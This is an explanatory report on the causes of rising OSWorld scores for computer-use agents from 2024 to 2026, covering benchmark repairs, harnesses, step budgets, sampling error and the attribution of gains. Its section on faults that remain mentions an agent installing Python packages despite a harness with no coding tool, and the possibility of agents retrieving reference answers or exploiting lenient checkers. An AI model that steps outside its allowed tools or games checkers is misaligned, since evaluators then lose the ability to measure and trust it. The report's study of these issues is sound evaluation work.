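# What raised the scores of computer-use agents between 2024 and 2026

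## What is a computer-use agent, and how much did scores rise?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and sometimes code. Earlier AI assistants mostly used software through special-purpose tools that programmers had to build for them, but a computer-use agent can try to operate any program that a person can operate with a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released computer use as a public beta in October 2024. OpenAI released an agent named Operator in January 2025, and by June 2026 Google had built computer use into its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

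All three companies cite scores on OSWorld, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) that appeared in April 2024. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a dozen models on the benchmark's 369 desktop tasks, and the best scored 12.24%. By mid-2026 the leading scores were between 83% and 90%. Possible causes include changes to the test, stronger models, better software around the models, more steps and attempts per task, and several kinds of training.

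### One task, step by step

For example, an agent might be asked to change cell B4 to 250 in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, and save the file. It starts with the written instruction and a screenshot of the desktop. A vision-language model, which reads the screenshots and chooses each action, locates B4 and outputs a command such as `click(212, 318)`. Software around the model passes the command to the computer and takes a new screenshot, which now shows a border around B4. The model then outputs `write('250')` and `press('enter')`, with a new screenshot after each, and `hotkey('ctrl', 's')` to save. Calc may then open a box asking whether to keep the file's current format. If it does, the model has to detect the box in the next screenshot and click the right button before outputting `DONE`, which ends the attempt.

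That is five actions before `DONE`, and any of them can go wrong. The first click depends on grounding, which means turning a described target, such as "cell B4", into the right screen coordinates. An error of twenty pixels can put the number in B5. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude counts pixels to work out how far to move the cursor, and that training it to count accurately was critical. The same post compares the model's view of the screen to a flipbook because the model receives still images rather than video, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two images.

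The harness, which some authors call the "scaffold", is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory, helper models, image handling and limits. The model and harness were separate from Claude's first computer-use release. Developers had to supply the computer themselves and send the model screenshots, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. Harness choices determine what information and tools the model has. Xie and colleagues gave their models only the three most recent observations and actions. A sample OSWorld prompt in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) supplies the machine's password, recommends copying and pasting over retyping, and explains how to declare a task infeasible.

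A trajectory is the recorded sequence of screens, thoughts and actions in one attempt at a task. The step budget is the maximum number of actions an agent may take on one task. Xie and colleagues set it at 15, which they judged enough for most tasks. Later testers allowed 50, 100 or 150.

### How OSWorld works

Each OSWorld task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state after every attempt. The machine runs Ubuntu Linux with real applications, including the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Of the 369 tasks, 268 use one application and 101 use several. Many come from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and they often start in the middle of a job, with a file already open. Eight tasks need Google Drive and can fail to load when network addresses change, so XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark,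 says on its *OSWorld* site that testers may drop them and report on 361.

Xie and colleagues model a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent observes only part of the machine's state. For example, a screenshot may not show whether a spreadsheet was saved to disk. Each action moves the machine to a new state, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the task.

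A program called a checker computes the reward from the final state. It retrieves evidence from the machine, such as a saved file or the browser's cookies, and compares it with what the task requires. The benchmark has 134 functions for this. In the spreadsheet example, the checker would open the saved file and read B4. An agent that typed 250 but never answered the format box would therefore get no points. An agent could get full marks by changing the file with a line of code instead of using the mouse. Some checkers give partial credit, so a headline percentage is an average of points, which is close to but not exactly the share of tasks completed.

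Thirty of the original tasks are impossible, for instance because the application lacks the requested feature, and the agent earns credit on them by outputting `FAIL`. A program that immediately output `FAIL` on every task would therefore score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%, more than any model in the 2024 paper scored from screenshots alone.

Checking only the final state also gives little information about how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some of the gap could come from sloppy work that still reached the correct final state, and some from legitimate approaches that the subgoals did not cover, so the lower score is not necessarily more accurate.

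The human baseline of 72.36% comes from computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before. Their median time per task was just under two minutes. The baseline therefore doesn't represent experienced office workers or an upper limit on scores. XLANG Lab kept the original study's figure when it repaired the test in July 2025, so recent comparisons set agents' scores on the repaired tasks against people's scores on the old ones.

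### The scores from 2024 to 2026

Developers publish some OSWorld scores themselves, using their own harness and settings. Other scores are labelled "verified". According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), this means either that the benchmark's maintainers ran the developer's agent themselves or that a trusted institution shared its monitoring data and trajectories with them. A verified score therefore does not always come from a run that an outsider repeated.

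The verified scores in the table come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's copy of the maintainers' workbook. Claude's first scores come from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. Two other self-reported results come from Steel.dev, a secondary tracker that lists no step budget for either.

| Date | System | Score | Step budget | Harness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
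| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | 15 | Simple prompt loop; text description of the screen | Run by OSWorld's authors (Xie and colleagues) |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 14.9% | 15 | Screenshots only | Self-reported (Anthropic) |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22.0% | 50 | Screenshots only, improved prompt | Self-reported (Anthropic) |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Operator model | 38.1% | Other than 50 | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | Self-reported (OpenAI) |
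| Aug 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | 150 | Several cooperating agents, with code | Verified (Yutori) |
| Oct 2025 | OSAgent | 76.26% | Not listed | Developer's own | Self-reported (Steel.dev) |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 | Agent framework with code; best of 10 attempts | Verified (Yutori) |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | 100 | Agent framework with code | Verified (Yutori) |
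| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | One model, no coding actions, one attempt | Verified (Yutori) |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Not listed | Developer's own | Self-reported (Steel.dev) |

The starting score of 12.24% overstates what the agents of 2024 could do from screenshots alone. GPT-4 reached it without seeing the screen, by reading the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen with their coordinates. This listing removes most of the grounding problem. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.80%. Adding the tree to the screenshots raised GPT-4V's score from 5.26% to 12.17%, but lowered Gemini Pro Vision's. Claude Fable 5 worked without the tree, so its score is better compared with 5.80% than with 12.24%.

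Settings affect the scores in the next rows nearly as much. When Anthropic raised the budget from 15 steps to 50 and improved the prompt, the same Claude model's score rose from 14.9% to 22%. OpenAI's launch score of 38.1% is harder to compare. Steel.dev lists the same model at 32.6% with 50 steps and notes that the launch score used a different budget. On the repaired test, the maintainers measured OpenAI's computer-use-preview model at 31.3% with 50 steps and 30.5% with 100. These scores are about seven points below the launch score, but the gap does not show that OpenAI overstated its result, because the budget and the test had changed and the model version may have too.

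With *CoAct-1* (2025), elaborate harnesses began to appear near the top of the list. The system uses three cooperating agents. An orchestrator splits the goal into subtasks, a programmer solves some of them by writing and running code, and a GUI operator handles the rest on screen. Its score also depended heavily on the number of steps allowed, falling to 39.8% with a limit of 15.

Which agent first beat the human baseline of 72.36% depends on whether unverified claims count. The AGI Company claimed 76.26% for OSAgent in October 2025. The first verified score above the baseline was Agent S3's 72.6% that December, and the margin was less than the value of one task. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task, and a judge picked one to submit, a method called best-of-N. With one attempt per task and Opus 4.5 as its model, the same framework averaged 66.0%. Models working without such a framework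 did not pass the baseline on the verified list until April 2026, when H Company's Holo3 scored 80.4% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%.

The top scores of 90.2% and 86.0% measure rather different things. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% as a single model working through the graphical interface. Intelligence Indeed, a Chinese automation company, scored 90.2% with a full agent framework that could also run code. The company's press release, distributed by GlobeNewswire (2026), reports 325.59 points out of 361, with a weaker 78.81 out of 93 on tasks that cross several applications.

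Both scores come from single runs, and small differences at this level mean little. Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for the early score of 22% ran from 17.8% to 26.2%. The same kind of calculation gives a margin of roughly 3.6 points either side of 86.0%. Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5, an average of five runs on a revised harness, was close, at 85.0%.

No later score has passed 90.2%. Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026. The benchmark's maintainers now point visitors to OSWorld 2.0. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

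### Why the causes matter

The best score rose by 78 points in 27 months. Whether to expect similar progress on harder work depends on where those points came from. If most came from repairs to the test, such as correcting a faulty checker or raising a step limit that had always been too low for the tasks, extrapolating the trend would be unsound, because each repair helps only once. If they came instead from inputs that can still grow, such as larger training runs or more software for agents to practise in, the trend is evidence that further gains are possible. That would somewhat weaken doubts that current methods can yield capable general agents, at least for work that happens on a screen.

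People close to the benchmark have offered different explanations. In July 2025, XLANG Lab attributed the success of two open computer-use models, UI-TARS and OpenCUA, mainly to large collections of human trajectories. It attributed the top scores on the leaderboard to frameworks built around reasoning models. It also suggested that better general training helps even when it isn't aimed at computer use, and cited OpenAI's o3, which scored 9.1% or 23.0% depending on the step budget. These explanations can all be true because they concern different systems, but they have different implications for future progress. Each additional hour of human recordings requires more labour, whereas a general improvement in reasoning would also improve computer use.

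Intelligence Indeed credits its 90.2% score mostly to the harness. It has a commercial interest in that explanation, and its press release does not name the underlying model, so outsiders cannot compare the agent with the same model running alone.

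## How much of the rise comes from changes to the test itself?

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, in July 2025, so the 12.24% at the start of the rise and the 86% to 90% at the end come from different versions. The repair probably explains between 0 and about 18 of the 78 points, though the evidence is thin. Most of the rise took place within one version or the other.

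### What XLANG Lab repaired

XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before the original release. Outside developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, and about ten people spent two months fixing them. The lab mostly changed the checkers and reworded instructions only when it had to, so that old and new scores would stay comparable. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld task by task, reports that most of the instructions changed.

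Some tasks no longer worked as intended because websites had changed. One depended on an export option that speedtest.net later removed, and Budget's car-rental site had started showing CAPTCHAs. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, such as "Fill all blank cells", which could mean every empty cell or only those in a certain range. In others, the checker rejected correct work. For example, one task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent should pass whether or not it also double-spaces the empty line between them.

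Fixing faults like these should raise scores, as should a new rule that gives partial credit when a checker compares documents. But some changes made tasks harder to pass. Certain tasks were originally marked as impossible because workarounds had been overlooked, such as a VS Code extension that changes the editor's background. XLANG Lab ruled out such workarounds by adding limits to some instructions, for example "using only built-in features". The net effect is therefore hard to predict from the list of fixes.

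### The same models on both versions

Six models have scores on both versions of the test. The original-test scores below come from Steel.dev for OpenAI's model, Codesota's *OSWorld* leaderboard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-72B, and, for the other three, Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (test)*, which doesn't list step budgets. The repaired-test scores, which Yutori lists, come from the maintainers' own runs without an accessibility tree or coding actions.

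| Model | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 32.6% (50 steps) | 31.3% (50 steps) | −1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% (100 steps) | 35.6% (100 steps) | +7.6 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 24.6% (50 steps) | 25.8% (50 steps) | +1.2 |
| Seed 1.5-VL | 36.7% (steps not listed) | 33.8% (100 steps) | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.8% (steps not listed) | 5.0% (100 steps) | −3.8 |
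| Kimi-VL-A3B | 8.2% (steps not listed) | 10.3% (100 steps) | +2.1 |

Three scores rose and three fell, for an average change of +0.5 points. With so few pairs, a true average anywhere from about −4 to +5 points is consistent with the data. Most of the apparent drop from OpenAI's launch score of 38.1% disappears when the scores are compared at the same budget of 50 steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the outlier, with a gain of 7.6 points. Part of that may come from the agent code, which XLANG Lab had to write itself for the Claude and OpenAI models, drawing on an earlier project and the companies' published examples. The table therefore doesn't show that the repair raised scores systematically, but it doesn't rule out a rise of several points.

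Another problem with using the six models in the table as a guide is that they are all weak by 2026 standards, so they would understate how much the repair raises Claude Fable 5's score. A broken task lowers an agent's score only if the agent could otherwise have done it. If the repair made 10% of the tasks passable for the first time, an agent that solves 30% of tasks would gain about 3 points, while one that solves 86% would gain almost 9.

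Scaling up other models' gains on the repaired test suggests, roughly, that the repairs account for 0 to 18 points of Fable 5's 86.0%. The top figure comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose gain was about 21% of its repaired-test score. The same calculation gives 4 points with UI-TARS-72B and no gain with OpenAI's model. The human baseline sets a looser limit. People passed 72.36% of the original tasks, so at most 28% can have been impossible to pass in 2024. The true share was probably much lower, because many of those people were using unfamiliar software.

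The scores on each version of the test also suggest that the repair was not the main cause. The highest original-test score in Wizwand's list for May 2025 is 42.5%, from ByteDance's UI-TARS 1.5. Two months later, the best single model in XLANG Lab's re-runs on the repaired test was Claude 4 Sonnet, at 43.9% with 50 steps. Scores rose by about 30 points on the original test and by another 42 on the repaired one, where Fable 5 reached 86.0% with 100 steps. There was almost no jump between the May and July scores, although some of the later 42 points could still come from repaired tasks that only stronger agents can do.

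Epoch AI found that the maintainers had also changed about 10% of the repaired version's instructions since July 2025, which is unusual for a benchmark used to compare results over time. Dropping the eight Google Drive tasks raises a score by at most about two points. An agent that scores 86.0% on the other 361 tasks would score 84.1% on the full 369 if it failed all eight.

Published trend lines often combine scores from different versions of the test. Anthropic's chart of its Sonnet models uses the original OSWorld for earlier models and OSWorld-Verified from Sonnet 4.5 onward, with a note explaining the switch. TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs* reports the rise from 14.9% to 72.5% as a single series. The 14.9% score also came from a run with only 15 steps.

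### Self-reported scores and sampling error

Another possibility is that developers inflate the results they publish themselves. Where a model has both kinds of score on the repaired test, the two nearly agree:

| Model | Self-reported | Verified (one run, 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% (average of 4 runs, official framework, 100 steps) | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% (screen actions only, steps not listed) | 63.3% |
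| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% (settings not listed) | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% (average of 5 runs, Anthropic's revised harness, 100 steps) | 86.0% |

This is reassuring about these four models, though developers who expect a poor result can choose not to submit their agents for verification. If the maintainers had repeated the test, Kimi K2.5's identical scores would be a mild coincidence, so they may have checked Moonshot AI's records instead.

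Chance alone could produce the gaps between the verified scores of 83.6% for Pointer's agent, 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 82.8% for Coasty's agent. The standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n). With 361 tasks and 80% success, it is about 2.1 points, so a 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the score. For the difference between two such agents, the interval extends nearly 6 points either side if their results are independent. The real margin is usually smaller because both agents attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, but gaps of less than a point still don't establish an order among the three.

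That formula treats the 361 tasks as a sample from a larger pool of possible desktop tasks. Scores vary less when an agent repeats the same tasks, because it passes some nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. Yutori reports that Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with about 2.5 from the formula. Variation that small does not easily explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 7.6 points, so the repair and the new harness are the likelier causes.

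An agent can get the same total score on two runs while passing different tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026), a separate test of how agents handle individual interface elements, ran several models twice on 278 tasks. No model's total changed by more than 1.4 points. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, scored 52.5% both times, but its result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) documents the same problem on OSWorld, where an agent can complete a task once and fail it on the next try. A score of 86% therefore doesn't mean that an agent can reliably do 86% of the tasks.

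The overall trend holds despite all of this. Sampling error of 2 or 4 points can affect leaderboard positions, but it is small compared with a rise of 78 points.

### Faults that remain after the repair

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked whether recorded failures were real. They took 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failed, 57 of them from OSWorld-Verified. Two AI models independently judged every trajectory using its screenshots, reasoning and actions. Without seeing the models' answers, two groups of people then reviewed 104 trajectories, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure.

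Across the five benchmarks, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). On OSWorld, 17.5% were wrong. Its checkers had rejected eight valid solutions, and two more failures came from broken tasks, one of which required the agent to display the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

With only 57 trajectories, the true OSWorld rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 29%. Judging the trajectories was also difficult. On the 104 that everyone reviewed, the share marked as wrong ranged from 7.7% for one AI judge to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

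Claude Fable 5 failed 14% of its tasks. If 17.5% of those failures were scored wrongly, its score would be about 2.5 points too low. The real figure could be higher, because better agents make fewer mistakes while faulty tasks stay faulty, so faults should account for a growing share of the remaining failures. On the other hand, Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not count undeserved passes.

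Some checkers pass work that should fail. Epoch AI describes a task that asks the agent to zoom out of a spreadsheet so that the cells are easier to click. The checker accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10%. Another checker is too strict because it requires a car rental to start and end at noon, a condition that isn't in the instruction. One Epoch AI author classified every task for the review, and a second checked a random sample. They estimated that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, even after the repair, and regarded that rate as normal for an AI benchmark.

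Other benchmarks have similar problems. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks and found seven with tasks that did not properly test the intended skill and seven with unreliable scoring. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks. They also advise against relying on websites that keep changing. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on such websites.

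If a tenth of the tasks are invalid, an honest agent could be expected to score about 90% at most. Differences between top scores may then depend on how agents handle faulty tasks rather than on how well they use a computer.

Part of the rise may also come from better programming rather than better pointing and clicking. Epoch AI's review found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, where it types text commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts, especially when editing spreadsheets. Agents with coding tools have an advantage on these tasks, but a harness without such tools doesn't fully prevent the shortcut. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no coding tool. An agent listed under "no coding actions" on the leaderboard may therefore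 still have used code.

Part of the rise may also come from models getting better at guessing what people want, which is useful in an assistant but is a different skill from operating software. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on several slides, without making clear whether to move the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was fair. They found that people who knew the usual conventions for slides or code had less trouble with such instructions, and a model that has learned those conventions would presumably have less trouble too.

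### Training on the public tasks

Anyone can download OSWorld's tasks, checkers and reference answers. Xie and colleagues also publish the trajectories behind the verified scores, which would let a developer train a model on worked solutions. Epoch AI rates the risk that test material has leaked into training (contamination) as medium. It adds that an agent with internet access could in principle look up the reference file during a task, but says it knew of no agent that had done so.

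OSAgent is the best-documented case of training close to the test. According to Steel.dev, its developer trained it by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's virtual machines and on the developer's own browser environments. The training may not have included the test tasks, since the same machines can run other exercises. But practice with the same copies of LibreOffice and GIMP could easily raise an agent's OSWorld score more than its skill with unfamiliar programs.

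No one knows how many points contamination has added to the leading scores. Keeping OSWorld's applications out of training would give a cleaner measure of the effect, but the faulty tasks allow an easier check. In one, the agent has to calculate a median price. The stored answer is 24.93, while Epoch AI calculated 25.27. An agent that kept giving the stored answers to tasks like this one, without any working that led to them, would probably have seen those answers before.

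## How can a gain be divided among causes that work together?

Human recordings, reasoning models and harnesses have each been called the main reason for the best scores. The summary of XLANG Lab's July 2025 post credits the recordings for the success of leading models generally, but its evidence comes only from UI-TARS and OpenCUA, the most successful models with public technical details. Specialised models like these scored 25% to 40% at the time, while general-purpose models scored 35% to 44% and agent frameworks 45% to 61%.

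Adding up the credit that each explanation claims could give more than the whole rise, because the causes make one another more effective.

### Why the order of changes matters

The usual way to measure a cause's effect is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed. The verified leaderboard allows some rough comparisons of this kind. For example, Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% on its own and 81.5% inside an agent built by the company Pointer, both with 100 steps. The harness seems to add 9.4 points. However, Pointer's agent can run code, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the coding tool from that of the rest of the harness.

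When two things change, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which one changes first. Yutori has verified scores for two Claude models at two step budgets, and Xie and colleagues say their team uses the same settings and environment for all such runs.

| | 15 steps | 100 steps | Gain from more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.6% | 8.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 62.9% | 20.0 points |
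| Gain from the newer model | 15.8 points | 27.3 points | 35.8 points from both changes |

If a developer starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 steps and switches to the newer model first, the score rises by 15.8 points, and raising the step budget then adds 20.0. If the developer raises the budget first, the extra steps add only 8.5 points and the newer model then adds 27.3. The final score is 62.9% either way, but the newer model gets 44% of the credit in the first case and 76% in the second.

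Made separately, the two changes would add a total of 24.3 points, 11.5 fewer than they add together. This difference is called the interaction. A likely reason is that a weak model often spends extra steps repeating a mistake, while a stronger one can use them to notice the mistake and recover.

An ablation that removes a component from a finished agent measures how much the component adds when everything else is in place. If one team went back to the old model and another went back to 15 steps, they would report losses of 27.3 and 20.0 points. Those losses would add up to 47.3 points, more than the total gain of 35.8, even though both teams had measured correctly.

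### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. With two causes there are only two orders:

- Model: ½ × (15.8 + 27.3) = 21.55 points
- Steps: ½ × (8.5 + 20.0) = 14.25 points

The shares add up to the full 35.8 points, and neither cause benefits from being counted first or last. The rule gives each cause the gain it produces alone plus half of the interaction. The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the scores shows that half of the 11.5-point interaction belongs to the model. The separate figures can be more useful than the average for deciding what to do next. A developer who had only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could expect about 8.5 points from the larger budget, not 14.25.

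Each of these four scores comes from a single run. The older model was run in July 2025 and the newer one in October. If repeat runs vary by about 1.5 points, as they did for Agent S3, the margin of error is roughly 3 points for each Shapley value and 6 for the interaction. The interaction is therefore probably real, at least on these tasks.

The choice of starting point affects the split more than this noise does. With 50 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 35.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scores 58.1%. If the comparison starts from 50 steps instead of 15, the total gain is 27.1 points, with 24.8 from the model and 2.3 from the added steps. The steps' share falls from 40% to 8% because most of their benefit comes before the fiftieth step. For the whole rise since 2024, 15 steps is the natural starting point because the earliest scores used that budget. But a claim that "steps account for 40%" is meaningless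 unless it gives both step budgets.

### More than two causes

Three causes can be introduced in six different orders. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) divided progress in image recognition among computing power, training data and better algorithms. Nobody had trained a model for every combination of old and new inputs, so they fitted a statistical model to published results and used it to predict the accuracy of the missing combinations. They then averaged each cause's contribution over the six orders.

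Their answer depended heavily on which systems they compared. Algorithms accounted for 70.6% of the improvement from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 24.9% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the still later BiT-L. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the same averaging method for text models and finds weak evidence that computing power has mattered more than algorithms since 2014.

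Doing this for computer-use agents would be much harder. The rise in OSWorld scores has at least seven possible causes, counting demonstration data, reasoning training and reinforcement learning separately. Even if each had only an "old" and a "new" setting, a full division would need scores for 128 combinations and an average over 5,040 orders. Some combinations may not make sense. For instance, a developer may be unable to train a model by reinforcement learning until demonstrations have taught it to succeed occasionally.

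Causes can also overlap, so adding up the results of separate ablations can overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements to small language models one at a time and measured how much training computation each one saved. Multiplying the individual savings gave a predicted gain of 21.7 times, but the actual gain from combining the improvements was 7.9 times.

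In the Claude example, the separate gains added up to less than the joint gain, whereas here their product is greater than the joint gain. Harness features could easily overlap in the same way. A checking step and a second attempt might both fix the same failed task, so each would look valuable alone, but using both would add little more than using either one.

### Percentage points and log-odds

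A percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every score. An agent that improves from 50% to 51% eliminates one in fifty of its failures, while one that improves from 90% to 91% eliminates one in ten.

Log-odds give more weight to a percentage point gained near 100% than to one gained near 50%. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A rate of 50% gives 0 and a rate of 90% gives about 2.20. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 90% to 91% adds 0.12, about three times as much. The gap between Claude Fable 5's 86.0% and Intelligence Indeed's 90.2% is 0.40, about the same as the gap between 50% and 60%.

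In the Claude example, the model gets about 60% of the credit on either scale, because all four scores are in the middle of the range. Erdil and Besiroglu also found little difference when they repeated their division in log-odds. For instance, the algorithms' share of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L fell from 24.9% to 24.0%.

However, the interaction can depend heavily on the scale. Jedi is a grounding model that finds screen coordinates for a separate planning model. Yutori reports scores for two OpenAI models as planners with Jedi, and for o3 alone, all with 100 steps. XLANG Lab reports 5% for GPT-4o alone but doesn't state the step budget.

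| | Alone | With Jedi | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29.3% | 24.3 | 2.06 |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 28.0 | 1.25 |

Jedi helps the stronger model slightly more when gains are measured in percentage points, but it helps the weaker model much more when they are measured in log-odds. The harness's Shapley share is similar on both scales, at 57% and 55%, but whether the harness becomes more or less valuable as models improve depends on the scale. A prediction that better models will make harnesses unnecessary may therefore depend on which scale was used to compare them.

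Log-odds have weaknesses too. They exaggerate small errors in scores near zero. If GPT-4o's true score were 4% instead of 5%, Jedi's gain would rise from 2.06 to 2.30. They also assume that an agent can reach 100%, which matters for scores near the top. If faulty tasks limit an honest agent to about 90%, Fable 5 has far fewer real failures left to fix than log-odds imply.

### When a score is missing

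The Shapley calculation for two causes needs all four scores, and often one doesn't exist. For example, with 100 steps, o3 scores 23.0% alone and 53.1% in GTA1, a harness developed by Salesforce and two universities. GPT-5 scores 63.4% in GTA1 with 100 steps, but Yutori has no score for GPT-5 alone in the same setup.

Going from o3 alone to GPT-5 in the GTA1 harness raises the score by 40.4 points. If the harness is added first, it accounts for 30.1 points and the newer model for 10.3, a ratio of about three to one. The split could be different if GPT-5 replaced o3 before the harness was added, but nobody has published that result.

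The missing score can still be treated as an unknown, x. The harness's Shapley value is then (93.5 − x)/2 and the model's is (x − 12.7)/2. This gives a range of answers:

| GPT-5 alone (assumed) | Harness | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 23.0%, no better than o3 | 35.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 40.0% | 26.8 points | 13.7 points |
| 53.1%, equal to o3 in GTA1 | 20.2 points | 20.2 points |
| 63.4%, no benefit from GTA1 | 15.1 points | 25.4 points |

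The harness is the larger cause only if GPT-5 alone would score below 53.1%, and the available scores can't show whether it would.

The nearest available number is a verified score of 53.6% for the automation company UiPath's own agent with GPT-5. It shouldn't be used to fill the gap, because that agent is itself a harness and had only 50 steps. The two GTA1 scores might not be fully comparable either, since the o3 run dates from July 2025 and the GPT-5 run from October, and the developers could have changed the harness in between.

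### Measuring gains in training compute

Another approach is to convert every improvement into the amount of extra training that would have produced the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the improvement.
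2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate the amount of computation, C′, that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the improvement has the same effect as using five times the training computation. The same measure applies to better training methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a gain of 2 means that an algorithm reaches the same prediction error with half the computation.

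Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for tools, prompts, agent software and other additions to finished models. Most additions improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. For example, an agent framework called LATS let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a programming test. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training computation, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation for each answer, which that figure doesn't include.

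The OpenCUA models allow a rough calculation for OSWorld. On Yutori's list, the 7-billion-parameter model averages 24.3% with 15 steps and 28.2% with 50, while the 32-billion-parameter model averages 29.7% with 15 steps. Starting from the smaller model with 15 steps, the extra steps add 3.9 points, and making the model 4.6 times larger adds 5.4. If each doubling of size adds the same number of points, the extra steps help about as much as tripling the model's size. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 3 only if both models trained on the same amount of data. Each average comes from just three runs, so the true figure could easily be 2 or 5.

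A common unit makes it easier to compare improvements measured on different tests, and it shows roughly how much compute it would take to get the same gain by training a larger model. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a high value can simply mean that extra training does little for that task. They could often calculate only a lower bound, and some of their estimates from fitted trends were implausible, including one of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning combined with majority voting on a mathematics test. They also gave no figure for many kinds of agent software, because a model can't do some tasks at all without it. That limits the method's use for early computer-use agents, whose underlying models often scored close to zero alone.

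The size of a gain also changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach an easy target and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. A gain measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one.

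### What outsiders can't test

Anyone with access to a model can run it with a different harness or step budget, but finding out how it would have performed without its demonstration data or reinforcement learning requires repeating the training. Leading laboratories publish few ablations of this kind, which is the main obstacle to dividing the rise in scores among its causes.

This is why XLANG Lab had to base its explanation about human recordings on UI-TARS and OpenCUA. OpenCUA's best model scored 34.8% at the time, compared with 43.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but the lab had no comparable information about how Anthropic had trained Claude. The lack of training information also limits the Claude example, because the newer model's 21.55 points include the effect of everything Anthropic changed between the February and September 2025 releases. More recordings of people using computers, more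 reinforcement learning or better general training could each explain most of that gain, and the four scores would be the same in each case.

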